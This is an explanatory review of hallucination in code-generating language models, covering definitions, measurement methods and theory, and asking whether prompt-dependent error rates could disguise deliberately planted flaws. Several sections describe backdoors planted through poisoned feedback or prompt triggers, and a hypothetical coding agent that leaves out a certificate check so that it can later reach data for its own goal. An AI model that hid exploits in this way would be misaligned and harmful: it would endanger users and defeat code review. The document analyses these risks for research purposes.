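# Prompt-dependent hallucination in code-generating language models, and whether it can conceal deliberate malicious output

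## Hallucinations, flaws and planted exploits in generated code

Code-generating language models turn written requests into software. Programmers use them through assistants such as GitHub Copilot and general chat services, and increasingly let them work as agents that edit a whole project. Much of the resulting code is fine, but some of it relies on software that does not exist, and some has security holes. How often either happens depends partly on the prompt, the text the model receives. An attacker, or conceivably a model, could also put a security hole into code on purpose, and the result can look just like an ordinary error.

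### How a model writes code

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a bracket. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe the procedure. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and all the tokens it has already produced. The system draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the step with the longer text. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product with one factor per token:

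$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability of each generated token depends on the prompt. Any change to the prompt, even one unrelated to the task, can therefore change the probabilities of the code that follows, so some dependence of flaws on the prompt is to be expected.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the system picks each token. At temperature 0 the system always takes the most probable token; higher temperatures flatten the distribution, so less probable tokens come up more often. Suppose a model has written `requests.get(url`, the start of a Python command that fetches a web page, and assigns a made-up probability of 97% to a closing bracket and 3% to a continuation that switches off a security check. At temperature 0 the check always stays on. With the same model and prompt, it is switched off in about 3 answers out of 100 at temperature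 1, and in about 15 at temperature 2.

Setting the temperature to 0 should in theory make a model's output repeatable, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which the openly available model Qwen3-235B was given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The answers differed because computers round off when they add numbers of very different size, so the order of addition slightly changes the sum. Servers change that order depending on how many other users' requests they are handling. When the company rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

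This sort of variation may be harmless. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced between 6 and 11 different programs per experiment at temperature 0, all of them correct, which differed in things like variable names and comments. A difference such as a missing security check would matter more. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) uses three independent solutions per task to find out whether vulnerabilities are reproducible properties of a model or accidents of single samples. *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (2026) uses ten runs per task, for 69,000 programs in all. One bad answer is weak evidence about a model, so it is more useful for researchers to compare how often a flaw appears across many answers.

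The prompt usually starts with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the model, followed by the user's request. *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* used a system prompt that instructed the model to answer only with code in a given language and explained that the user would supply a function's signature and description. An agent's prompt keeps growing as the agent reads files and runs commands and tests, because the results are added to the prompt before the agent continues.

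The agent name in a system prompt may affect how reliably a model writes working code. Jiang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 under two agent names, "agent-x" and "claude-code", on ten programming tasks with eight attempts at each. On a reliability score from 0 to 1, it got 0.988 as "agent-x" and 0.793 as "claude-code". This is weak evidence at best, because with only ten tasks, failing two under one name is enough to produce a gap of that size. The score measures whether the code worked, and adding a check for insecure patterns changed neither figure.

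### Packages and registries

Programmers build on code that others have published in bundles called packages. A single command downloads and installs a package from a public store called a registry. PyPI, the Python Package Index, is the registry for Python, and npm is the one for JavaScript. *Dispatch from PyPI Land* (Maria, 2026) reports over 700,000 projects on PyPI, and *Open Source Package Ecosystem* reports more than two million packages on npm. Nobody knows more than a small fraction of these names, and a plausible name that is missing from the registry looks much like one that is in it.

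Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, asked 17 models for help with an npm package called dotenv-vault-lite, which does not exist. Sixteen answered as if it did. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave an install command, a usage example, configuration options and a security tip.

Registries also change quickly. PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects that year, about 350 a day, so a name that is missing now may exist next month. A package hallucination is therefore a reference to a package that was not in the public registry when the model generated the code.

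### Hallucination, bug, vulnerability and backdoor

A *code hallucination* is generated code that looks plausible but refers to things that do not exist, or departs from the request or its context. Researchers disagree about which errors count. Dasu and colleagues ask whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without replacing the things it depends on. By this test, a wrong boundary in a sorting routine is an ordinary error, while an import of a nonexistent module is a hallucination. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses a broader definition, which includes any code that fails to run or does something other than what the user asked for. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 60 papers in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* and list the difference between a hallucination and a mistake among the open problems.

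A *bug* is an unintentional fault. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) applies the word to security flaws too, but only inadvertent ones. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists many definitions of the term, and the most common one doesn't specify how the weakness arose. NIST's simplest definition of a *backdoor* is an undocumented way into a computer system. AI researchers use the word more broadly, for hidden behaviour in a program or model that gives someone an advantage and appears only under certain conditions.

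These categories partly overlap. If a model invents a package and nobody has registered the name, the install command fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. The name becomes dangerous once an attacker registers it, a practice known as slopsquatting. The risk then depends on where the application uses the package. MiniMax-M3, the model with the lowest hallucination rate in Dasu and colleagues' study, described a nonexistent package called @secure-io/sanitize as a Microsoft library for cleaning up HTML that users submit. If an attacker had registered that name, a developer who trusted the answer would be relying on the attacker's code to sanitize hostile input.

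Many vulnerabilities in generated code do not involve made-up names or any other invention. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), one prompt led Google's Gemini to write a file-download function open to path traversal, a flaw that lets a visitor reach files outside the intended folder. The paper's scan did not flag this flaw in the code IBM's watsonx wrote for the same prompt. For a page where users change their email address, Perplexity wrote code that handled passwords as plain text, while Amazon's CodeWhisperer used hashing, which scrambles them irreversibly.

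### One line of code and four ways it could arise

When a program contacts a web server over an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate, which ties its identity to a cryptographic key. The program is supposed to check the certificate before it trusts the server. The Python library requests does so by default, and one option turns the check off:

```python
response = requests.get(url, verify=False)
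```

The connection is still encrypted, but the program no longer verifies who is at the other end. According to MITRE's *CWE-295*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, an attacker who gets between the two machines can pose as the trusted server and feed the program false data. GitHub's *Request without certificate validation*, the documentation for an automatic scanning rule, advises never using the option. OpenStack's *Validate certificates on HTTPS connections to avoid man-in-the-middle attacks* is a little milder. It notes that many libraries offer such an option and says the people who deploy the software should be able to choose their level of risk. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) uses the line as its model example of a fix by deletion, because simply removing the option restores the check.

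Everything in this line exists, so it is an ordinary error under Dasu and colleagues' debugger test. It would be a hallucination under the broader definition if the user had asked for a verified connection. A comment above the line claiming that the connection is verified would make it a hallucination even under the narrow definition, because the comment would be false.

The line may be **an ordinary error**. Programmers often turn off certificate checks, for instance to silence an error message while testing. *Okara* (2026), a study of Android apps, found 7,375 snippets of faulty certificate-checking code across 3,944 apps and describes complete bypassing of the check as widespread. Models learn from human-written code, so a habit this common is likely to appear in their output. In that case the flaw is accidental, because nobody chose the line for the harm it can do.

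It may be **an error that an outsider later exploits**. MITRE's catalogue includes a router that fetched new firmware with the check switched off, so an attacker in the right position could substitute a malicious version. The flaw starts out as in the first history, and only the later attack is malicious. Landwehr and colleagues point out that an inadvertent flaw can be as dangerous as malicious code once an intruder exploits it. Tracing a break-in to this line of code shows an investigator that somebody attacked, but not whether somebody planted the line.

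Someone may have planted a flaw in generated code by tampering with the model's training data or with the coding tool around it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user with no special access can bias a model towards insecure code by prompting it and upvoting the bad answers, if the developer later trains on that feedback. Such a flaw counts as planted because a person chose it for its effect, even though the model pursues no aim of its own. An attacker could also tie the behaviour to a trigger, a feature of the prompt that is irrelevant to the task, so that prompts without the trigger would produce clean code.

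Or it may be **a choice by the model in pursuit of a goal**. For example, a coding agent might have come, through its instructions or its training, to pursue an objective that a weak connection would serve, such as later access to the data passing over it. "Choice" and "deliberate" here mean that the model selected the output because its effect serves a goal, whether or not the model is conscious. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes what is needed to establish this for deceptive outputs in general: evidence that the system pursues an objective, that it internally represents misleading the recipient as advancing that objective, and that it selects its output on that basis.

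Reading a line of code does not reveal which of these histories produced it. Shi and colleagues make the same point with the example of a model that wrongly tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical support. The model may lack the facts, may have learned to agree with users, or may have an objective that the user's false belief serves, but the sentence is identical in each case. They conclude that distinguishing these cases depends on which explanation of the output is best supported, and that the output alone is not enough.

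Landwehr and colleagues were more optimistic in 1994. They granted that malicious flaws could pass for accidents, but thought people should be able to tell the two apart in practice, since hardly anyone writes a Trojan horse (a program that poses as useful while abusing its user's access rights) by mistake. This argument depends entirely on the accident being improbable, so it works for a program with elaborate hidden code but has almost no force for a single option that programmers routinely type innocently.

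A flaw's origin still matters, even though the same deletion repairs the line in every case. Landwehr and colleagues noted that code review and testing are a reasonable response to accidental flaws, whereas malicious ones may call for more trustworthy programmers and more penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the system. The difference matters even more with a model, because a planted flaw, unlike an accidental one, casts doubt on everything else the same model or tool has produced.

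### The two questions

Does the prompt change how often a model's code contains such flaws? And could that variation hide planted ones?

There is plenty of direct evidence that hallucination in generated code depends on the prompt. Dasu and colleagues found that it rose by 21 percentage points when a request was presented as routine work instead of as a question. Whether this variation can conceal deliberate malicious output is harder to establish. Suppose a model omits the certificate check in 3% of its answers to one prompt and 6% of its answers to another. The second prompt may resemble the sloppier code in the training data, contain an attacker's trigger, or relate to some goal of the model's. An observer who already expects error rates to vary with wording could give the same innocent explanation in all three cases.

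A study can establish that generated code is flawed and that the flaws depend on some feature of the prompt without establishing that someone or something intended them. Discussions of the subject often conflate these three findings.

Researchers have rarely tested directly whether prompt-dependent hallucination can conceal deliberately malicious code. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for misleading model output and found that those for strategic deception, in which a model misleads to serve a goal, were still limited and at an early stage. An answer therefore has to draw on counts of invented packages, experiments that vary the wording of a request or the people the code is said to be for, and studies of models that researchers deliberately trained to write harmful code. Trials of whether reviewers catch planted flaws are also relevant, as are examinations of a model's internal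 activity and written reasoning.

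## How hallucination in code is defined and measured

Researchers borrowed the term hallucination from work on ordinary text, where they distinguish two kinds. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source the model is working from. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the regulator rejected it. *CodeMirage* (Agarwal, Pei and colleagues, 2024) describes an *extrinsic* hallucination as one that adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. The summary would contain one if it also gave a price per dose that the article didn't mention.

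Code is easier to check than prose because a computer can run it and anyone can look up whether a package exists. A program that calls an invented function usually stops with an error, even if the user's request never mentioned it. But running the program doesn't reveal whether the generated comments, function names and explanations are accurate.

Cossio also relays a formal argument that hallucination is inevitable. Let $f$ be a function that gives the one correct output for every input, and let $h_i$ be the model after training stage $i$. The model hallucinates if every stage gets at least one input wrong:

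$$\forall i \;\exists s : h_i(s) \neq f(s)$$

The proof constructs an $f$ for which this is true by listing the training stages and the inputs in order and defining each $f(s_i)$ to differ from $h_i(s_i)$. It shows that a wrong answer to some input must exist, but not how common wrong answers are, so it has little bearing on measured rates. It also assumes one correct output per input, whereas many different programs can fulfil the same request.

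### What the main definitions count

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, count as hallucinations only explicit conflicts between the code and the user's request, the surrounding code, or public knowledge such as how a library works. They wanted to capture failures to recall information and exclude failures of reasoning, but finished code rarely shows which occurred. They therefore limited the definition to immediately obvious conflicts, which they argue faulty reasoning seldom produces.

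Liu and colleagues give the example of a task that defines a sequence of numbers whose value at position 1 is 3. One program sets that value to 1, which contradicts the request, so they class it as a hallucination. Another program starts correctly but then refers to a term it hasn't computed yet. It is just as useless, but they class it as a reasoning error. They also exclude syntax errors, unfinished code and programs that meet only some of the requirements from their definition of hallucination.

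Their annotators reviewed 3,120 programs from five models and found hallucinations in 1,134 (36%). Even the best model passed the tests on only 48% of tasks on average, so many programs failed without containing a hallucination. Other programs contained hallucinations but still passed. About 7% of the hallucinations were useless statements, such as a line that never runs, which rarely cause errors.

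*CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses a much broader definition based on running the code. It counts any program that looks plausible but doesn't run as expected or doesn't meet the requirements, so both of the sequence programs would qualify. It sorts the failures by symptom. *Mapping* hallucinations mishandle data types or structures, *naming* hallucinations refer to things that are undefined or don't exist, *resource* hallucinations exceed limits such as memory, and *logic* hallucinations give wrong results or become repetitive. *CodeTD* (2026) uses a simpler rule, counting any code that doesn't solve the stated problem as a hallucination, whatever the cause. Logic errors account for about 78% of the incorrect code there, and Liu and colleagues would probably not count many of them as hallucinations.

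Agarwal and colleagues define hallucinated code as code with any one of these defects: dead or redundant code, syntax errors, logical errors, poor handling of unusual situations, and security vulnerabilities or memory leaks. Code with a vulnerability therefore counts as hallucinated even if it does everything the user asked for.

Code written for a real project depends on facts that no public source contains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, tested six models on 230 Python tasks from real repositories, with ten answers per task. One task depended on the project's function `generate_default_observer_schema_dict`. A model instead called `generate_default_schema`, which the project didn't contain. Such conflicts with the project made up 25% of the hallucinations, compared with 44% for conflicts with the task's requirements and 32% for conflicts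 with general knowledge. These are shares of the hallucinations found, so they don't show how often the models hallucinated. The models were also weak by today's standards. The best, GPT-3.5, solved about 10% of the tasks at the first attempt.

Some definitions are deliberately narrow. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) covers conflicts with facts about libraries, such as nonexistent modules, functions and parameters, but excludes syntax errors, which it likens to bad grammar. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark in which models fill gaps in existing code, leaves out logic errors because confirming them requires project-specific tests or human judgement. Its results are therefore a lower bound on how much models hallucinate.

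### Mistakes and hallucinations

Gao and colleagues try to separate hallucinations from ordinary mistakes. They say mistakes come from weak learning or ambiguous input, may go with low confidence, and are fairly easy to spot. Their example is `pritn("Hello")`, a misspelling of Python's print command. They describe hallucinations as fluent and often confident, but with no basis in the input or in fact, such as a confident call to `calculateSquareRoot()` when the library has no such function.

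This distinction works for `pritn` and `calculateSquareRoot()` but doesn't hold up well beyond them. Both calls fail because the name doesn't exist. A function that Agarwal and colleagues print as an illustration refers to `yaml.Baseloader`, where the real name is `yaml.BaseLoader`. The error is both a misspelling, like `pritn`, and a reference to something the library doesn't contain, like `calculateSquareRoot()`. Agarwal and colleagues don't mention the wrong name, and present the function as a robustness problem because it doesn't check whether a file exists before opening it.

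Confidence does not reliably separate hallucinations from ordinary mistakes. In Dasu and colleagues' study of requests that cannot be fulfilled, 19% of hallucinated answers included a warning that something might be wrong but still supplied the code. Gao and colleagues note that a model can assign high probability to false output. They also classify faulty logic both ways, listing "wrong logic" as a typical mistake and "logic flow violation" as a category of hallucination.

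The debugger test of Dasu and colleagues asks whether someone could repair the code without replacing what it depends on. It does better because it doesn't rely on the model's confidence, but it doesn't clearly classify cases where the model uses a real function unsuited to the purpose. Dasu and colleagues treat this as an error if the function could satisfy the request under some reading, and as a hallucination if the model's output describes behaviour the function doesn't have.

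### One insecure function under seven schemes

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the model had to read a file in YAML, a common format for settings. The original programmer had used a safe loading function, and the model used an unsafe one. Here is a shorter function with the same weakness:

```python
import yaml

def read_settings(text):
    """Return the settings in a YAML document."""
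    return yaml.load(text, Loader=yaml.Loader)
```

Code that parses YAML with `yaml.Loader` works correctly on ordinary documents. But `yaml.Loader` can also create arbitrary Python objects, so an attacker who controls the document can make the program run commands. If the user's request didn't mention security and the tests contain only ordinary documents, checking the code against them won't reveal this vulnerability.

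| Scheme | How it classifies the function | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | No explicit conflict with the request, surrounding code or library | Probably not |
| Tian and colleagues | Runs and returns the expected result | No |
| *CodeTD* | Solves the stated problem | No |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Security vulnerability | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Breach of an unstated security requirement | Yes |
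| *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* | Library, function and parameter all exist | No |
| Dasu and colleagues | Ordinary error that a debugger could repair | No |

The same function counts as a hallucination under two schemes and probably not under the other five. The count also depends on the wording of the request. If the user had asked for safe loading, the same line would contradict the request, and Liu and colleagues would count it. A measured hallucination rate can therefore change with the prompt even when the code stays the same.

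### Requests that cannot be fulfilled

On an ordinary task, a failed test may be due to a bug or a fabrication. Dasu and colleagues removed this ambiguity by writing 270 requests that nobody can fulfil, so that any straightforward attempt is a fabrication. Some ask for the impossible, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others mention things that don't exist, such as an algorithm called "Zeta-Gradient BFS" or a Rust package called `serde_ultra`. A third group contains misspelled package names and classic problems with a twist, for which a sensible answer does exist. Each request comes with a note on what is wrong with it. To catch models that refuse everything, the researchers added 91 control tasks, each a request changed just enough to make it solvable.

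Seventeen models with openly available weights were tested on all 361 prompts. They ranged from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On the 270 trick requests, 54% of the answers were hallucinations, 31% were refusals, and 15% were other sound answers, such as using the correctly spelled package. The hallucination rate ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. The models wrongly refused only one of the 1,547 control requests.

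Larger models were much better at recognising theoretically impossible requests. Models with at least 80 billion parameters hallucinated on 32% of those requests, compared with 84% for models with 7 billion or fewer. When requests involved plausible things that don't exist, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers ran models with up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form and larger ones at full precision. Within the same family, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B each hallucinated on 46% of the trick requests.

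The request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of model explained 15%. Thirty-three requests caused hallucinations in at least 16 of the 17 models, and ten caused none in any model.

This benchmark adds a measure of how often models fabricate when they should refuse. Its results also suggest that hallucination is not always due to ignorance, since some answers state the problem and then ignore it. In a security setting, an answer that mentions a flaw and then includes it might look deliberate. A more ordinary explanation is that, as Gao and colleagues note, many evaluations encourage models to guess by rewarding an answer over an admission of uncertainty.

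The exact percentages apply only to this set of requests, which the researchers generated from templates and ran once on each model. They didn't test closed models, which include the strongest ones available at the end of 2026.

### The measuring instruments

**Registry lookup** compares the package names in generated code with a list of packages that exist. Compiling the list takes some care, because a correct reference to anything missing from it would be counted as a hallucination. For *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) started with every name in Rust's public registry. They then had to add five packages that come with the language, the packages used in its compiler, and alternative names that programmers use in code for registered packages.

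A lookup can also miss hallucinations. One model that Dasu and colleagues tested recommended a package called pywfm for reading files from an oscilloscope. The name is in the Python registry, but it belongs to an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015. A lookup will also miss an invented name if an attacker registered it before the lookup. And even when code contains an invented name, nobody might install the package. In Rust, as Zheng and colleagues point out, the programmer must also list the package in a separate configuration file before the system downloads it.

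**Execution tests** run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Lee (2025), in *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, warns that some hallucinations appear only when the program takes a particular path, so they can go unnoticed in a project. A crash can also hide later errors. The function with the misspelled `yaml.Baseloader` opens its file in a mode that Python doesn't recognise, so it stops before it reaches the misspelling. Conversely, sound code can fail because the test machine has an older version of Python or lacks a package. *CodeTD* adds that tests may be unavailable, incomplete, expensive, or unsafe to run.

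**Static analysis** examines code without running it. It is safe and fast, and it works well for missing modules or undefined names, but it can miss faulty logic. Of the hallucinations that Dasu and colleagues found, 47% installed, imported or called something nonexistent, which an automatic check could catch. Another 43% could run normally and contained false information only in a comment, a name or the explanation. A security scanner with a rule against `yaml.Loader` would flag `read_settings`, but it would report a vulnerability rather than a hallucination, and it would flag the same code if a person had written it.

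**Human labels** can cover things that automatic checks miss, but annotators need rules, and they disagree at the margins. Researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Liu and colleagues report values between 0.76 and 0.96, and Agarwal and colleagues an average of 0.76. Both groups achieved good agreement despite using incompatible definitions, because kappa measures how consistently annotators apply a set of rules, not whether the rules are right.

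**Model judges** are language models that grade other models' output, which makes it practical to label thousands of answers. Dasu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 and compared its labels with human labels on 138 answers. The two agreed on 130, or 94%. Correcting for the roughly 33% agreement expected by chance gives a kappa of (0.942 − 0.334) / (1 − 0.334), or 0.91. The judge found 93% of the hallucinations identified by the human, and 89% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations according to the human labels. Agreement on how a model had hallucinated was lower, at 67%.

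These figures may make the judge look slightly more reliable than it was. The judge was given the note explaining what was wrong with each request, which may have biased it towards the expected verdict. One author supplied the human labels and reconsidered each one that differed from the judge's. Most disagreements concerned answers that used a real package but invented one of its functions. The judge also often recorded an empty answer as a refusal when a model had run out of space before answering, so the researchers replaced its verdict with a fixed rule in those cases.

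### Rates per mention, per response and per task

Even with a single definition and error-free detection, the hallucination rate depends on what researchers divide by. Suppose a model answers each of ten tasks ten times, and every answer names four packages. Four answers to one task and one answer to another each contain one invented package, and the rest contain none. The rate is 1.25% if researchers count package mentions (5 of 400), 5% if they count answers (5 of 100), and 20% if they count tasks with at least one invented package (2 of 10).

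Studies count hallucinations in different ways. Tian and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of samples that contain a hallucination. Liu and colleagues report 1,212 separate pieces of hallucinated code in their 1,134 affected programs. For calls to library functions, Gao and colleagues describe both the average number of invented elements per call and the share of calls with at least one. If one of two calls contains three invented elements and the other contains none, the average is 1.5 and the share is 50%.

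A rate per task also rises with the number of attempts. Code benchmarks often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers passes the tests. The same formula works for flaws. If $c$ of $n$ answers to a task contain a flaw, the probability that a random selection of $k$ answers includes at least one of them is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If one of ten answers is flawed, someone who reads five of the ten, chosen at random, has a 50% chance of seeing the flawed one. The rate per response is the most useful measure for comparing two prompts, because it estimates how often a single answer to each prompt will be flawed.

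The choice of tasks also affects the rate. Tian and colleagues built their benchmark from problems on which particular hallucinations had already occurred often. The rates they report, from 33% for GPT-4 to 62% for Gemma-7B, are therefore probably higher than these models would show on problems chosen at random from the same source.

### Where planted flaws end up in the counts

None of these definitions or instruments records whether a flaw was intended, so a planted flaw is classified by its symptoms. If an attacker had arranged for a model to write `read_settings`, Agarwal and colleagues would count it as a hallucination, while Dasu and colleagues would count it as an ordinary error. It would not appear in the results of Tian and colleagues, who leave security risks to other safeguards, such as running code in an isolated environment.

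*CodeMirage*, a well-known dataset of code hallucinations, consists of flaws that researchers requested. Agarwal and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as a "code hallucination generator" and write plausible but incorrect code with a specified type of defect. Of the 1,137 resulting programs, 243 are in the category for security vulnerabilities and memory leaks. The flaws are labeled hallucinations even though they are deliberate in the functional sense, since the model produced them to meet a request for flawed code. Annotators who checked 200 of the programs chose the requested type of defect 81% of the time, but they were not asked whether a flaw looked intentional.

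The team also trained a small model, CodeBERT, on this dataset to recognise the types of defect. It correctly classified 59% of the programs from one source and 68% of those from another. Even a perfect score would not have shown that it could tell planted defects from accidental ones, because both would have the same label if they were of the same type.

The category closest to a disguised exploit is what Dasu and colleagues call task substitution, in which a model quietly solves a different problem or drops one of the user's constraints. It accounts for 13% of the hallucinations in their study. In 88% of those cases the code could run normally, and only the accompanying description was false. Code would fall into this category whether the model dropped a security requirement to serve some goal or merely reproduced a memorised textbook solution.

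## What theory says about inferring intent from flawed code

An observer who suspects that someone planted a flaw has to ask how likely the same flaw would be by accident. Theories of hallucination help answer this by explaining why even a well-trained model invents things and which inventions to expect.

### Why models make things up

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts well will also invent facts, at least arbitrary ones that can't be worked out from a rule. One of their examples is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. New text is full of such sentences, so a good predictor has to give some probability to ones it hasn't seen. When the model writes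 text, it produces new sentences of this sort about as often as people do. Almost all of the model's are false, because false combinations of person, dish and restaurant far outnumber true ones.

The proof depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if the claims it generates with a given probability turn up about that often in real text. To estimate how many true facts the training data lack, they count the facts that appear exactly once. The method goes back to Alan Turing: if many items in a sample turn up only once, many others probably haven't turned up at all. Let $m$ be the number of facts that appear once, divided by the number of training documents $n$. With a probability of at least 99%,

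$$\text{hallucination rate} \geq m - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

where $|F|$ is the number of true facts of this kind and $|H|$ the number of plausible falsehoods. The last two terms are usually tiny. If half of the lunch posts in the training data report a lunch that no other post mentions, a calibrated model will make up about half of the lunches it reports.

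This result assumes accurate training data and a model that writes without a prompt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, add prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". They compare writing an answer with an easier task, deciding whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge of validity through a simple rule: accept an answer if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of plausible wrong answers, and otherwise reject it. Suppose someone tests this rule on a mixture of half valid answers and half random errors, and it is wrong in a fraction $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of cases (for "is it valid"). The rate at which the model itself generates errors is then

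$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $V$ is the set of valid answers. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the answers above the threshold and how often those answers occur in real text.

The factor of 2 comes from considering the rule's two kinds of mistake separately. Each wrong answer that the rule accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is at least twice as much. The model assigns too low a probability to each valid answer that the rule rejects. Real text contains these answers, so a calibrated model must give answers below the threshold about the same total probability as they have in real text, and any of that probability not assigned to valid answers goes to errors. If the rule is wrong 10% of the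 time, $|V|/|E|$ is 1% and $\delta$ is 2%, the model generates errors at least 17% of the time.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data also puts a lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, so the bound gives no reason to expect errors about them, and models rarely make any.

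This theory may not explain invented package names. Kalai and Vempala note that most published articles are mentioned several times, so their theorem doesn't explain why models invent references. They suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, since a model has to store much more than titles. Packages are probably similar to articles in this respect, because their names recur in documentation, tutorials and other people's code. A disabled certificate check is easier to explain as a pattern copied from the training data, which Kalai and colleagues classify as "garbage in, garbage out".

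Later training stages could correct many of these errors, but the usual way of grading models works against this. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, guessing never scores lower than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software fix passes the tests.

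Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, used 4,326 factual questions to show that grading on accuracy alone rewards guessing. They had GPT-5 answer each question twice and withhold the answer if its two attempts disagreed. Its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, which would have lowered its rank on an ordinary leaderboard. But when each error lost a point, withholding answers raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28. They propose stating the penalty in the question. If an error loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure. The same problem could produce insecure code without any intent, because a test suite that never checks for a vulnerability gives full marks to a program that has one.

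### Why the rate changes with the prompt

With prompts included, a model's error rate is an average over all the prompts it receives:

$$\text{err} = \sum_c \mu(c)\,\text{err}(c), \qquad \text{err}(c) = \sum_{r \in E_c} \hat p(r \mid c)$$

The first factor, $\mu(c)$, is how often prompt $c$ occurs, and $\text{err}(c)$ is the total probability that the model gives to the wrong responses $E_c$. The bound constrains only the average error. Suppose a pretrained model is asked about a birthday that its training data never mentioned. If it abstains half the time and otherwise picks at random from 365 days, it will be wrong in 0.5 × 364/365, or 49.9%, of its responses. The same model will almost never be wrong about Einstein's birthday. Its error rate could be the same for every prompt only if it had learned equally little about every subject, or if it always abstained.

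This argument covers prompts that ask for different things. For two wordings of the same request, a different mechanism is plausible. A model predicts how a text continues, so the wording can affect what kind of text it seems to be continuing. Suppose that careful programmers' code has a certain flaw 10% of the time and careless programmers' code 40% of the time, and that the model imitates the careless kind with probability $w$. The flaw rate is then

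$$\text{err} = 0.10\,(1-w) + 0.40\,w$$

At $w$ = 30% this comes to 19%, and at $w$ = 57% it comes to about 27%. A phrase that made the request sound more amateurish could produce that increase without any trigger or goal. Real models may not work like this. No theorem implies that an irrelevant phrase must change $w$, but ordinary training doesn't keep $w$ fixed either.

### Objections to the theorems

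Kalai and Vempala deny that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it uses a database of answered questions and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Their bound applies to calibrated models, and the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant tends to damage calibration. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to the assistants that programmers use.

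Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model will very probably hallucinate if it gives substantial probability to statements outside its training data, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone doesn't help as long as the model keeps producing new statements. Users want programs that nobody has written before, but the result does not necessarily extend to code generation, because the proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for arbitrary names but poor for code in general, where rules of syntax and logic separate many valid new programs from invalid ones.

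Even unavoidable errors can be very rare. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies algorithms that see examples from an unknown language and must produce new strings in that language. For some collections of languages, an algorithm can succeed only if it is allowed infinitely many errors, but those errors can make up a share of its output that shrinks toward zero.

### From side effect to strategy

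These theories describe how accidents happen, so they can't establish intent. Shi and colleagues place misleading outputs on a spectrum from behavioural, where an output misleads as a side effect of training, to strategic, where the model selects it because misleading someone serves an objective. In between, a weak goal may influence the output without anything like full strategic reasoning. As in their supplement example, the label depends on which explanation of the output is best supported.

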